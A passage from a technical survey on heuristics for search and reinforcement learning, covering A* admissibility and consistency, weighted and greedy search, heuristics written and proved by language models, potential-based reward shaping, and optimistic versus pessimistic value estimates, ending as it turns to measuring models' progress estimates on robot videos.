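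Goldberg and Harrelson also point out that A* is Dijkstra's algorithm run on reduced costs. Dijkstra's algorithm expands states in order of their distance from the start. That distance in reduced costs is g(s) + h(s) − h(start), which gives the same order as g + h. The algorithm relies on costs never being negative, and consistency ensures this.

An admissible heuristic h also gives an optimistic potential, Φ = −h. Here the optimal value V* of a state is minus its true remaining cost, so if h never overestimates that cost, Φ never lies below V*. Whether optimism or pessimism is better for an agent that has to explore is a separate question. With a discount γ below 1, h estimates discounted cost, and the condition for consistency becomes h(s) ≤ c(s, s′) + γh(s′).

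### A wrong estimate with three states

A small example shows where the two theories differ. From the start S, an agent can go directly to the goal G at a cost of 3, or go to A at a cost of 1 and then to G for another 1. The heuristic is correct at S and G, with h(S) = 2 and h(G) = 0. But it gives h(A) = 5, when the true remaining cost from A is 1.

| Route | True cost | g + h after the first step | First shaped reward | Total shaped reward |
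|---|---|---|---|---|
| S to A to G | 2 | 1 + 5 = 6 | −4 | −4 + 4 = 0 |
| S to G | 3 | 3 + 0 = 3 | −1 | −1 |

A* expands S and finds A with a sum of 6 and G with a sum of 3. It then selects G and returns the route of cost 3 without expanding A. An agent that fully optimizes the shaped return still prefers the route through A, which returns 0, to the direct route, which returns −1. This gap of 1 is the same as under the true costs. But an agent that considers only the next reward goes straight to G, like A*, because moving to G gives −1 and moving to A gives −4.

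Admissibility therefore guarantees an optimal route even when the search stops at its first answer, while the shaping theorem guarantees an optimal policy only if the agent fully optimizes its return. The +4 for the step from A to G makes up for the −4, but the agent can learn this only by visiting A and continuing to the goal. A* could also find the better route by searching past its first answer, but with a heuristic that may overestimate, it could not rule out any open state without expanding it.

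An underestimate does not stop A* from finding the lowest-cost route. With h(A) = 0, A* expands A first and finds the route of cost 2. A small overestimate is also safe in this example, because any h(A) below 2 gives A a lower sum than G.

To use a progress estimate in A*, a program can multiply the fraction of the task that remains by the task's length. In a task of 20 steps, a score of 0.4 gives h = 20 × 0.6 = 12. If the model underrates progress, h is too high, and A* may return a path that isn't the shortest.

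Scores that jump at milestones regularly produce heuristics that are neither admissible nor consistent. Suppose the agent in Door Key needs 20 steps and picks up the key on the sixth, and the model scores every state before that at 0.1 and the state after it at 0.4. Just before the agent picks up the key, the heuristic h estimates that 18 steps remain when only 15 do, so it is inadmissible. Picking up the key then earns a positive shaped reward of −1 + 18 − 12 = 5, so the heuristic is also inconsistent. A consistent score could rise by at most 0.05 per step. Hart and colleagues warn that a heuristic will generally be inconsistent if it depends on something unrelated to the state, such as a random number. A language model that scores the same scene differently from one query to the next has the same problem.

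### Giving up some quality for speed

Hart and colleagues already suggested using a heuristic that sometimes overestimates when a good route is enough. Weighted A* does this by multiplying an admissible heuristic by a weight w greater than 1 and expanding the state with the lowest g + w × h. The route it returns costs at most w times as much as the cheapest. The proof is the one for A* with an extra factor of w. If the cheapest route costs 10, some open state on it always has a weighted sum of at most 10w, so with w = 1.5 the program cannot stop at a route that costs more than 15.

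Multiplying a heuristic by a weight tends to make it inconsistent, so the program must again either reopen states or leave them closed. According to *Anytime Heuristic Search* (2011), the bound holds even if the program never reopens a state, but not reopening can waste effort. The paper compares two programs that find a first route and then keep improving it. With an initial weight of 3, the one that postpones reopening expanded more than four times as many states as the one that reopens at once. If a program keeps a poor path to a state, every route through that state looks worse than it is, and the program expands other states instead.

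The paper also gives a tighter bound that a program can calculate while it runs. This bound is the cost of the best route found so far divided by the lowest unweighted g + h among the open states. If the route has a cost of 12 and the lowest sum is 10, the route's cost is at most 20% above the optimal cost.

### When order matters more than accuracy

As the weight grows, g matters less. Greedy search ignores g and always expands the state with the lowest h. In _When does Weighted A* Fail?_, Wilt and Ruml (2012) tested on several puzzles and navigation problems whether greedy search is the quickest way to find a solution, as many people assume. In some of them, search kept getting faster as the weight rose, and greedy search was the fastest. In others, greedy search expanded more states than weighted A* with a modest weight, and in two cases more than plain A*.

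The size of the error in h did not explain the difference. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the true cost, and the correlation between h and the number of steps left to the goal.

| Problem | Average error | Correlation with steps left | Greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towers of Hanoi | 29% | 0.97 | Fast |
| Sliding tiles, each move costs 1 | 33% | 0.71 | Fast |
| Sliding tiles, moving tile n costs 1/n | 29% | 0.37 | Slow |
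| TopSpin puzzle, turning 3 discs | 21% | 0.59 | Fast |
| TopSpin puzzle, turning 4 discs | 20% | 0.28 | Slow |
| Travel within and between cities | 45% | 0.02 | Slow |

The two sliding-tile problems are the same puzzle with different costs. The heuristic is slightly more accurate in the version where greedy search does badly. Wilt and Ruml explain that greedy search only needs the heuristic to put states in the right order. A perfect heuristic divided by 10 would be wrong by 90% everywhere and still lead greedy search straight to the goal. They conclude that greedy search is fast if h correlates strongly with the number of steps left, or if h is extremely accurate. This conclusion is based on a handful of problems and is not a theorem, but the argument about order holds generally. If a model's progress estimates were used in this way, rating every state 0.2 too low would matter little, but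 ranking a dead end above a state that can reach the goal would matter a good deal.

### Nearly perfect heuristics

A search that has to guarantee an optimal path depends more on the accuracy of h. _Predicting the Performance of IDA* using Conditional Distributions_ (2014) summarises analyses from the 1970s. In these analyses, the work grows exponentially with solution length if h is always off by the same percentage, but only in proportion to solution length if h is off by at most a fixed amount, such as 2 steps. The analyses assumed a single goal, a fixed number of choices at each state, and no two paths that lead to the same state.

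Helmert and Röger (2007), in *How Good is Almost Perfect?*, showed that common planning problems break these assumptions, with severe consequences. They considered a heuristic equal to the true remaining cost minus a small constant, and counted the states that A* must expand to prove that no cheaper plan exists.

In the Gripper problem, a robot with two arms carries balls from one room to another. With 16 balls, the shortest plan has 47 steps. If the heuristic is 1 too low, A* must expand 5,046,269 states, about half of all states. If it is 3 too low, A* must expand nearly all of them. The robot can carry the balls in any order, so a huge number of states lie on some shortest plan. In another example, the task is to move one block from the top of a tower of 14 to the bottom. A heuristic that is 1 too low forces A* to expand 2.6 million states.

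Most of this work goes into ruling out a shorter plan. Helmert and Röger report that FF, a planner that accepts any valid plan, solved all 20 standard Gripper tasks in a few milliseconds, while two leading optimal planners solved at most 8. In problems of this kind, an optimal planner gains little from a better heuristic unless the heuristic is perfect. Helmert and Röger recommend other improvements, such as having the planner recognise that the balls are interchangeable. Nearly perfect progress estimates could still be useful to an agent that only needs a good policy, because it does not have to prove that no better one exists.

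### Heuristics written by language models

Planning researchers have had language models write heuristics as programs. The model writes the program once for each domain, a family of tasks with the same kinds of objects and actions, and the planner then runs it on every state without querying the model again.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, gave models a formal description of a domain, two example tasks and sample heuristics from other domains, and asked for a heuristic in Python. They sent the same request 25 times, ran each program on training tasks with greedy search, and kept the one that solved the most. The test used 720 tasks, most of them much larger than the training tasks, from eight domains of the 2023 International Planning Competition.

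The heuristics from DeepSeek R1 solved 373 tasks. FF, a standard general-purpose heuristic, solved 243 in the same planner. The best of six traditional heuristics solved 324 in a much faster planner, and a heuristic trained by statistical methods solved 371. R1's 200 programs cost about $6 in total.

The prompt explicitly allowed inadmissible heuristics, and the results can greatly overestimate the number of actions needed. R1's heuristic for stacking blocks adds 1 for each misplaced block and 2 for each block on top of it. A tower of ten misplaced blocks scores 10 + 2 × 45 = 100, although 40 actions are always enough to rebuild it. The score still falls as blocks are removed from the tower, and the planner solved 66 of the 90 tasks in this domain with R1's heuristic, compared with 24 with FF.

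A bad heuristic can make a plan long or make the search fail, but it cannot make a plan invalid, because the planner applies every action according to the rules. In Miconic, where a lift takes passengers to their floors, R1's heuristic led to several plans of up to 1,500 steps, while plans found with FF's never exceeded 800. In a floor-painting domain, R1's heuristic solved 4 of 90 tasks and FF's solved 10.

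Tuisov, Vernik and Shleyfman (2026), in *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics*, used heuristics written by a language model for tasks with numerical quantities. They too used greedy search, which doesn't guarantee short plans. With ten heuristics from GPT-4.1, their planner solved 247 of 360 tasks, while the best single conventional planner solved 217. A combination of six conventional heuristics solved 295, but its designers had chosen the six by their results on the same tasks. The language-model method requires a person to translate each domain into code by hand.

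### Heuristics with a guarantee

Testing a heuristic on examples can't show that it is admissible, since a single overestimate in an untested state may make the planner miss the best plan. *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning* (Phung, Drexler and colleagues, June 2026) avoids this problem by having the model, Kimi K2.5, write a program that selects small sets of facts about a task, called patterns, instead of writing the estimate itself. For each pattern, the planner ignores all other facts and solves the simplified task exactly. Every plan for the real task also works in the simplified one, so the simplified task's optimal cost is never higher than the true cost.

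_Learning Admissible Heuristics for A*_ (2025) describes a simplified Rubik's Cube that keeps only the eight corner pieces, which reduces the number of positions from 4.33 × 10¹⁹ to about 88 million. A computer can store the exact distance to the goal for each of these positions.

The heuristic is admissible whichever patterns the model picks, and a poor choice only slows the search. The planner divides each action's cost among the patterns so that the sum of their estimates stays admissible. Phung and colleagues had the model revise its program over 100 rounds, using scores from training tasks as feedback, and tested the best program in each of seven domains on 30 tasks.

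The programs solved 61 of the 210 tasks. The two strongest methods that choose patterns without a language model solved 75 and 74. The whole deficit came from Miconic, where the model's patterns solved 4 tasks and the other methods solved 20 and 19. In the remaining six domains, the model's patterns solved 57 tasks and the other methods solved 55 each, which is too close to count as a lead. Patterns of the same size filled with random facts solved only 41 tasks, so the model's choices helped. The model's patterns gave weaker guidance than the best conventional patterns on most tasks, but the planner could evaluate them faster.

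LeanPlan, which Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues presented in October 2026, lets the model write any heuristic, provided that it also proves the heuristic admissible. The model, GPT-5.6 Sol, works as a coding agent in Lean, a programming language in which a small, trusted program can check mathematical proofs. To do this, it has to prove that the heuristic is 0 at every goal and that it is consistent. Each condition concerns only a single state or a single step, so the proof never has to deal with whole plans.

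The heuristic for Miconic counts 2 for each waiting passenger, who must board and leave, 1 for each passenger on board, and 1 for each floor the lift still has to visit. With the lift on floor 1 and one passenger waiting on floor 2 to go to floor 3, this gives 2 + 2 = 4, the length of the shortest plan (move, board, move, leave). No action lowers the count by more than 1, so the heuristic is consistent. It can be too low, however. If a second passenger wants to go from floor 3 to floor 2, the count is 6, but the shortest plan takes 7 actions because the lift has to visit one of the floors twice.

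An automatic check then rejects any candidate whose proof has a gap. Admissibility alone is easy to achieve, since a heuristic that is 0 everywhere is admissible. The candidate must therefore also solve at least as many training tasks as Scorpion, a leading optimal planner, and expand fewer states on the tasks that both solve. The model produced an accepted heuristic for each of the thirteen domains that Pereira and colleagues tried. On average, each domain cost about $17 and took 70 minutes.

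| Test tasks | LeanPlan | Scorpion |
|---|---|---|
| 900 from the 2023 competition | 281 | 221 |
| 270 from three new domains | 67 | 51 |
| 595 competition tasks larger than any training task | 53 | 13 |

The three new domains were not public before the experiment, so the model cannot have remembered heuristics for them. In the competition tasks, much of LeanPlan's lead over Scorpion comes from one domain, Spanner, where a worker on a one-way path must collect enough spanners before reaching a gate. The model's heuristic detects when too few spanners are left, and LeanPlan solved 72 of the 90 tasks to Scorpion's 30. Without Spanner, LeanPlan solved 209 tasks and Scorpion 191, and Scorpion did better in four of the ten competition domains. Pereira and colleagues ran the model only once per domain, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between runs.

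The proofs also depend on assumptions about the tasks, which LeanPlan checks before searching. It rejected three of the 1,170 test tasks that did not meet them. All actions must have the same cost, and the guarantee applies to the formal description of a task, which may be inaccurate. A robot with a camera usually has no such description, and neither Lean nor a simplified version of the task can establish that a model's score for an image is admissible.

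## Proofs about speed: when optimistic or pessimistic estimates help a learner

A progress estimate can speed up reinforcement learning mainly by changing which actions the agent tries early on, because the agent has to act to find out what its actions do. A planner already knows what every action does, so it can use a good heuristic to skip states. Proofs show that overestimates help some learning algorithms and underestimates help others.

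### Shaping as a first guess

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps a table with a number Q(s, a) for each action in each state. The number is its current estimate of the return after that action. When a step from s to s′ earns reward r, the program computes the target

r + γ × (highest Q-value in s′)

and moves Q(s, a) a fraction α of the way towards it.

Suppose a step in Door Key raises the model's score from 0.3 to 0.4 and earns no task reward, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5. An agent that uses shaping and starts with zeros in its table receives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.06, so its entry for this action rises from 0 to 0.03. Another agent has no shaping, but its table starts with the model's scores. Its entry starts at 0.3 and the target is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, so the entry also rises by 0.03, to 0.33.

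Wiewiora proved that if one learner starts from Q₀ and receives shaping, and another starts from Q₀ + Φ without shaping, the same experiences change their Q-values by the same amounts at every update. Their tables therefore always differ by exactly Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. As a result, the two learners choose actions with the same probabilities, as long as their rule for choosing depends only on the differences between Q-values. This is true of the greedy rule, which takes the action with the highest value, and of ε-greedy, which does the same but picks at random in a small share ε of cases.

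For a Q-learner, then, shaping amounts to an initial guess of the values. Wiewiora recommends writing that guess into the table. Grześ and Kudenko (2009) point out in *Learning Shaping Rewards in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that this is harder with a neural network, since nobody sets a network's individual outputs by hand. They add that training would quickly change the initial values, whereas shaping rewards continue throughout. However, a program can add Φ(s) to the network's output as a fixed term, which produces the same errors and updates as shaping.

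The equivalence fails when the potential changes during learning, as Müller and Kudenko (2025) note in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*.

### Learning from whole episodes

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly instead of keeping a table of values. In the simplest version, the program runs an episode and then, for each action the agent took, computes the change to the policy that would make that action more likely. It multiplies this change by the return the agent collected from that point on, so actions followed by high returns change the policy more than other actions do.

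The shaping terms cancel from any point in the episode onwards, as they do from the start. If the final state has potential zero, the return from state s onwards becomes G − Φ(s) instead of G. Each push is therefore multiplied by G − Φ(s). Because Φ(s) does not depend on the action, subtracting it has no effect on average, and a number subtracted in this way is called a baseline. The average effect is zero because the action probabilities in a state always sum to 1, so a uniform push on every action, weighted by how often the agent takes it, cancels out.

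A baseline does change the noise. Suppose that in some state the agent chooses equally often between action A, which returns 0.7, and action B, which returns 0.5. A single parameter controls the choice, and raising it makes A more likely. The update then weights the multiplier by +0.5 after A and by −0.5 after B.

| Potential of the state | Update after A | Update after B | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|
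| 0 (no shaping) | 0.35 | −0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| −1 | 0.85 | −0.75 | 0.05 |

All three agents move towards A at the same average rate. When the potential is 0.6, the average return from this state, every sample moves the agent towards A by the same amount. A potential of −1 makes the samples vary widely, so the agent needs many more of them.

But a baseline cannot direct the agent to a goal it has never reached. If every episode fails, G is 0 and the multiplier is −Φ(s). Each update then makes the last action slightly less likely, whatever it was, and over many episodes these changes average to zero. The updates therefore don't favor picking up the key over turning in circles, even if the model scores every state correctly.

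Most current policy-gradient methods also train a critic, a network V̂ that estimates the value of each state. The program need not wait for the end of the episode. It can multiply the push by r + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s), which measures how much better the step went than the critic expected. With shaping this becomes

r + γ[V̂(s′) + Φ(s′)] − [V̂(s) + Φ(s)].

The potential now gives the critic a head start. A new critic's outputs are near zero, so a step that raises the score from 0.1 to 0.4 gets a multiplier of 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.26, long before the agent first succeeds. As training continues, the critic learns the value minus Φ, and the effect disappears.

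Many programs compromise by adding up n real rewards before using the critic's estimate. The potential of the state n steps later then enters with weight γⁿ, which is only 0.12 for n = 20 and γ = 0.9. As n grows, shaping comes closer to being just a baseline. The same progress estimate can therefore help one version of an algorithm such as PPO explore and leave another version's exploration unchanged. *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning* (2019) adds potentials to a method with a critic and proves that the resulting method converges. In its tests, agents given these potentials learned faster on a grid with states they could not tell apart and on a simulated car in a valley.

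### Moving the whole potential up or down

Adding the same number to every score doesn't change how a model ranks the states. It can still change how fast an agent learns, because it can change whether the first update raises or lowers a Q-value. Müller and Kudenko show that if all Q-values start at the same number Q₀, an action's value rises only if its shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ)Q₀. When the value rises, an ε-greedy agent prefers to repeat the action. If the reward is lower, the value falls and the agent turns to actions it has not tried.

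With Q₀ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the threshold is 0.1. The step from 0.3 to 0.4 earns a reward of only 0.06, so the agent becomes less likely to repeat it, even though the step made progress. With Q₀ = 0, the agent becomes more likely to repeat the same step. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) cites work by Dann and colleagues for the same point, that the learning speed of ε-greedy agents depends on how optimistic the starting values are compared with the potential.

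Müller and Kudenko demonstrated this with a perfect potential. On a grid of 25 × 25 squares they set Φ = V*, so that the best actions had a shaped reward of exactly 0 and all others less. Agents that started at Q₀ = 1 had not learned the route after 100,000 steps, because every action disappointed them and they kept trying the rest. Agents that started at −1 had not learned it either. For them, the first action they happened to try in a state looked better than the untried ones. Starting at 0 worked quickly but left the agents unsure about actions they had not tried, and a start just below 0 fixed that. (The paper prints this last value as 0.01, but its argument requires −0.01.)

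Since choosing starting values for a neural network is awkward, Müller and Kudenko shift the potential instead. Subtracting b/(1 − γ) from every potential adds b to the shaped reward of every step except the last. They recommend

b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r,

where r is the usual reward for a step. For the agent with Q₀ = 1, b is 0.1 and each potential falls by 1. The step from 0.3 to 0.4 becomes a step from −0.7 to −0.6, which earns 0.9 × (−0.6) + 0.7 = 0.16 and clears the threshold.

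When the potential Φ(s) is negative, an agent earns a positive shaping reward, (γ − 1)Φ(s), for staying in state s. For example, a designer might use the score minus 1 as the potential, so that it measures how much of the task remains. At a score of 0.4 the potential is −0.6, and with γ = 0.9 the agent earns 0.06 per step for standing still. This does not change the best policy, because waiting forever earns a total discounted shaping reward of 0.6, the same as any other behavior from that state. But if the agent's Q-values start at 0 and it tries waiting first, the Q-value of waiting rises above those of the untried actions. A greedy agent will then keep waiting until a random action leads it to something better.

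Positive potentials have the opposite fault. A small step forward earns a negative shaping reward if the score rises by less than (1 − γ)/γ times its current value. At γ = 0.9, going from 0.8 to 0.85 earns a shaping reward of −0.035. Müller and Kudenko conclude that no continuous potential can give every small step a shaping reward with the correct sign.

The shift also cannot apply to final states, whose potential must stay at zero. If the designer has lowered all other potentials by 1, an agent that moves from a state scored at 0.8 to any final state receives a bonus of 0.2, whether that state is the goal or a failure. If the designer has raised them by 1, the agent loses 1.8 on the same step. An inexperienced agent may therefore seek out every ending in the first case and avoid every ending in the second.

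### The case for optimism

Wiewiora explains why, in tasks with a goal, it matters whether a learner's initial values are too high or too low. In deterministic environments, a learner whose values start too high first reaches the goal in at most a polynomial number of steps in the number of states and actions. The value of an action that doesn't lead to the goal falls each time the agent tries it, so the agent eventually tries the alternatives.

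The algorithm R-max builds on this principle. Grześ and Kudenko describe how it works:

1. Assume that any action the agent has tried fewer than m times in a state leads to the highest return possible.
2. Plan the best policy under this assumption, and follow it.
3. Record where each action leads and what it earns. Once the agent has tried an action m times in a state, replace the assumption with the recorded averages and plan again.

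The plan always takes the agent either to real reward or to something it has not tried enough, so the agent learns something whenever it falls short. Therefore, with high probability, the number of steps on which R-max's policy is noticeably worse than optimal is at most polynomial in the size of the problem.

To get this guarantee, the agent may have to test every action in every state m times. Asmuth, Littman and Zinkov (2008), in *Potential-Based Shaping in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combined R-max with shaping to reduce the number of trials. According to Grześ and Kudenko, R-max keeps its guarantee if the potential is admissible, meaning that Φ(s) is never below V*(s). Shaping lowers the value of every action in s by Φ(s), so with an admissible potential no action can be worth more than 0 after shaping. The agent can therefore assume a value of 0 for untried actions, which corresponds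 to Φ(s) under the task reward. Without the potential, it would have to assume the highest return anywhere in the task.

*Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Strehl, Li and Littman, 2009) measures how much an optimistic guess U(s, a) of each action's value reduces exploration. Suppose the goal is 5 steps to the right of a junction or 7 steps to the left. At γ = 0.9, the routes are worth 0.66 and 0.53. An agent with no guess assumes both are worth 1 and must test both corridors. If the guesses are 0.70 for right and 0.55 for left, the agent goes right. Experience can lower its estimate for right only to 0.66, which is still above 0.55, so it never needs to explore the left corridor.

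Ignoring logarithms, the general bound on R-max's poor steps grows with S²A, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. Strehl and colleagues replace the factor SA with the number of state-action pairs for which U(s, a) is at least V*(s) − ε, where ε is the loss the designer will tolerate. If U is a perfect guess, only about one action per state meets this condition, so with 1,000 states and 5 actions the factor falls from 5,000 to about 1,000.

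Once an overestimate passes the threshold, its size doesn't affect this count. For another algorithm, Delayed Q-learning, the bound depends on the sum of all the overestimates, so guesses that are slightly too high everywhere raise it only slightly. Both bounds describe the worst case, and Strehl and colleagues caution that they can be far too conservative for real problems. R-max often does badly in practice, which Rao and Whiteson, in *V-MAX*, blame on its random exploration of each state until it has enough data to replace its assumptions.

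Admissible potentials are hard to construct when the true values are unknown. Grześ and Kudenko's program computes one from an idealised copy of the environment, in which no wall blocks the agent and every action has its intended effect. Values in this copy are never lower than the true ones. The program then corrects the copy as the agent bumps into walls. These corrections can be too harsh if a few unlucky slips make a passage look worse than it is, so the program also restores some optimism once learning has stalled.

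There is no such argument for a language model's scores. If a designer somehow knew that the scores were never more than 0.2 below V*, adding 0.2 to each would make them admissible. The agent would then explore more, because more of the poor actions would look as if they might be best.

### When a good state gets a low score

Suppose the guess for going right at the junction is 0.50, although the route is worth 0.66, and the guess for going left is still 0.55. R-max sends the agent left, where it learns that the route is worth 0.53. That is still more than 0.50, so the agent never turns right and loses 0.13 on every later trip. An underestimate persists when it keeps the agent from trying a route, but the agent corrects an overestimate by acting on it. If the guess for going left had been 0.9, for example, the agent would have gone left, learned the true value and lowered the guess.

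An ε-greedy Q-learner sometimes tries low-valued actions, but it rarely takes several in a row. With ε = 0.1 and five actions, it picks a particular non-greedy action about once in 50 steps. If a better route begins with three such actions, the agent takes all three about 8 times in a million attempts. The invariance theorem guarantees that the best policy under the shaped reward still follows the better route, but the agent may never get the experience it needs to learn that the route is better.

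### The case for pessimism

Cheng and colleagues make the opposite recommendation for their method, Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning, which changes the reward at each step to r + (1 − λ)γh(s′) and lowers the discount factor from γ to λγ. Unlike an initial estimate in a table, h keeps contributing to the agent's reward as long as λ is below 1.

Suppose that γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, and that the model scores a dead end at 0.9. Staying there forever returns 0.74, while reaching a goal on the tenth step returns 0.39, even if the model scores every state on the way correctly. The best policy under this reward is therefore to enter the dead end and stay, and more experience cannot change that until λ rises. If the model instead scores the dead end at 0 and every state on the route to the goal at half its true value, the agent still heads for the goal.

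Cheng and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any policy π, the loss compared with the best policy splits exactly into two parts:

V*(start) − V^π(start) = regret + bias.

Regret arises because π is not yet the best policy for the changed problem. A small λ makes regret easier to reduce, but the agent must still choose well in every state it passes through, because the real episode continues after the short planning horizon ends. Bias arises because the changed problem may have a different best policy from the original. The bias is zero at λ = 1, and at every λ if h equals V*.

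The bias is at most (1 − λ)γ times the sum of

- the amounts by which h underestimates V* along the best policy's path, discounted by λγ per step, and
- the amounts by which h exceeds the best value in the changed problem along the agent's own path, discounted by γ per step.

The difference in discounting has a large effect on the bound. At γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.5, an underestimate of 0.1 all along the best path adds at most about 0.1 to the bound, while an excess of 0.1 all along the agent's path can add about 5. The excess also depends on the agent's path, which changes during training and which the designer cannot check in advance.

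This excess disappears if the heuristic is "improvable", which means that in every state at least one action satisfies

r + γh(s′) ≥ h(s),

with an average over the possible next states if chance is involved. Here a state scored at 0.4 that gives no reward needs a next state scored at about 0.44 or more when γ = 0.9. The dead end fails the test, since 0.9 × 0.9 is only 0.81. A heuristic that is 0 everywhere passes if rewards are never negative, and so do the true values of any fixed policy, however bad.

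A potential is consistent if no action ever earns a positive shaped reward, and improvable if every state has some action whose shaped reward is at least 0. V* meets both conditions, but a progress estimate may meet neither. On a 20-step task, a perfectly accurate progress score rises by 0.05 per step. At γ = 0.9, it fails the improvable condition in states where the score is above 0.45, because discounting then subtracts more than the next step adds. The designer can avoid this by converting the score into a discounted value, such as 0.9⁹ when ten steps remain.

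Improvability alone does not guarantee that the agent finds the best policy. In the row of ten cells, Cheng and colleagues tried two guesses, both improvable because each was the values of an actual policy. At λ = 0.5, the agent found the best policy only with the random policy's values. The other policy was short-sighted and went left for a reward of 0.1. With that policy's values, the agent had no reason to go past the penalty of 0.2 on the right.

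The theorem also shows that adding the same constant to h everywhere changes neither regret nor bias, so an estimate that is uniformly too high is harmless here, at least if the task never ends. An estimate that is too high in only some places does harm. Cheng and colleagues prove that existing methods for learning cautious values from recorded data produce improvable heuristics. They conclude that inadmissible heuristics are desirable for learning a policy, in contrast to planning.

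### Tests on simulated robots

Cheng and colleagues tested the method in 2021 on five simulated robot tasks, without a foundation model. They used soft actor-critic as the base algorithm, which trains a policy together with a critic. Each comparison covered 30 runs with different random seeds.

In one task, an arm had to reach a target and received a reward of −1 per step until it did. The heuristic was the step's reward minus 100 times the distance to the target. Agents guided by this heuristic learned the task much faster than the others. Soft actor-critic did poorly both alone and with the same heuristic as a shaping potential. This potential was negative everywhere except at the target, so plain shaping gave the arm a bonus for keeping still.

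In the other four tasks, simulated robots had to hop, run, walk or swim, and received a reward at every step. The heuristic was a network trained on recordings of earlier, half-trained policies to predict returns. Guided agents learned faster overall, though the gain was minor for the running robot, and in the swimming task they may have settled on a worse solution. Shortening the horizon with a heuristic of 0 did not speed up learning, so the predictions contributed to the gain. For the hopping robot, the best λ was about 0.95, and performance fell when λ rose above 0.98.

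Plain shaping did worse than no shaping. Cheng and colleagues suggest this happened because shaping changes the scale of the rewards, to which soft actor-critic is sensitive, and because it leaves the horizon as long as before. Their comparison also put shaping at a disadvantage, because they tuned the base algorithm's settings on the original reward and λ separately for each task, but did not retune anything for the shaped reward.

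### Two algorithms and two kinds of error

R-max uses estimates differently from Cheng and colleagues' Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning. In R-max, the estimate stands in for experience the agent does not have yet, and m trials replace it. The harmful error is a low score for a good state, because it prevents those trials. In Cheng and colleagues' method, the estimate is part of the reward, and the agent receives it again on every visit. The harmful error is a high score for a bad state, because visiting the state does not correct it. The method leaves exploration to the base algorithm, so its proofs do not show that a low score is harmless to an agent that has yet to find the goal.

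Using a model's scores in plain shaping with Q-learning is closer to R-max, since the scores serve as a first guess. States that the model overrates are a greater risk when the designer gives the agent the raw score as a reward or keeps λ low for a long time.

Gupta, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, need only one estimate, Ṽ, which may be too low, and a number β that makes up for it. They assume that

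V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s)

in every state, so βṼ is admissible even where Ṽ is not. The number β measures the quality of the estimate. If no state's score is below half its true value, β = 2 is enough. A single good state with a twentieth of its true value pushes β up to 20 for all states, and no β works if the model gives 0 to a state from which the agent could still succeed.

The algorithm is a modified version of UCBVI, which adds a bonus to the value of rarely tried actions and shrinks that bonus as the agent gains experience. The modified version scales the bonus with Ṽ, so that states with low scores attract less exploration, and caps the learned value of each state at βṼ.

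The cap lets the agent rule out actions. Suppose the best action in a state is worth 0.8, and another action earns nothing now and leads to a state that the model scores at 0.3. If β = 2, the other action can be worth at most 0.6, and the agent soon stops taking it. If β = 3, the limit is 0.9, so the agent has to try the action to find out whether it is worth more than 0.8. The agent stops visiting any region it can reach only through actions it has ruled out.

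### How large the gain can be

Gupta and colleagues measure learning speed by total regret, which is how much less return the agent collects over T episodes than the best policy would. For their algorithm, regret is at most the sum of two terms. The first comes from ruling states out and grows only with the logarithm of T. The second grows with the square root of T, as it does for UCBVI, but counts only the states that the estimate could not rule out. In their example, an agent starts in the middle of a maze with the goal on the right, and a good estimate rules out the left half of the states. The bound of Strehl and colleagues, by contrast, counts at least one action in every state, including states that the agent never needs to see.

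This gain requires that the learner be given β or calculate it during training, which Gupta and colleagues show is possible. The learner uses the estimate as a limit on a state's value, and a program that only adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward does not give the learner that limit.

In *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process*, Dai and Walter (2019) prove a theorem about how little the reward alone may achieve. They study tasks that never end, in which the agent maximises its average reward per step. They define the cost of getting from one state to another as the total reward the agent misses on the way, compared with earning the maximum at every step. Their measure of difficulty is the highest such cost between any two states, when the agent always takes the way with the lowest cost.

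The paper's example has two states, and at each step the agent can stay or try to switch, which succeeds with probability 1/20. Suppose that each step falls 0.11 short of the maximum reward in the worse state and 0.01 short in the better state. Switching takes 20 steps on average, so the expected total shortfall is 2.2 when moving to the better state and 0.2 when moving back. The difficulty is the larger of the two, 2.2. A potential that is higher by 1 in the better state changes both shortfalls to 1.2, which lowers the difficulty to 1.2. No other potential can lower it further, because the two shortfalls always sum to 2.4.

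The proof for larger problems uses the same loop. Shaping subtracts from the cost of the trip back whatever it adds to the cost of the trip out, so the larger of the two costs can't fall below half their sum. Dai and Walter conclude that shaping can at best halve the difficulty and at worst double it, provided that the difficulty is finite and even the best policy earns less than the maximum reward on average. For UCRL2, an algorithm that explores optimistically like R-max, the bound on total regret is proportional to this difficulty, so even a perfect potential can at most halve that bound.

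The theorem limits a bound for one family of algorithms, and actual learning times can differ by more. Dai and Walter expect that shaping could matter more with discounted rewards or ε-greedy exploration. Müller and Kudenko's grid is such a case. With the same perfect potential, agents either learned the route quickly or had not learned it after 100,000 steps, depending on their initial Q-values.

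## Measurements of how accurate models' progress estimates are

The theory leaves open which states real models score too high and which too low. Several research teams have studied this using recordings of robots, without training an agent. They have a model score a video at regular intervals and compare the scores with human labels or with the time elapsed in the video. Their results for the same model can differ widely, depending on the metric and on how many failures the recordings contain.

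### Getting a number out of the model

The most direct way to get a progress estimate from a model is to ask for one. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed general-purpose models one frame per second of a video, in order, and asked them to rate completion from 0 to 100 at each frame. An older method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), shuffles the frames first so that the model cannot simply give each frame a higher number than the last.

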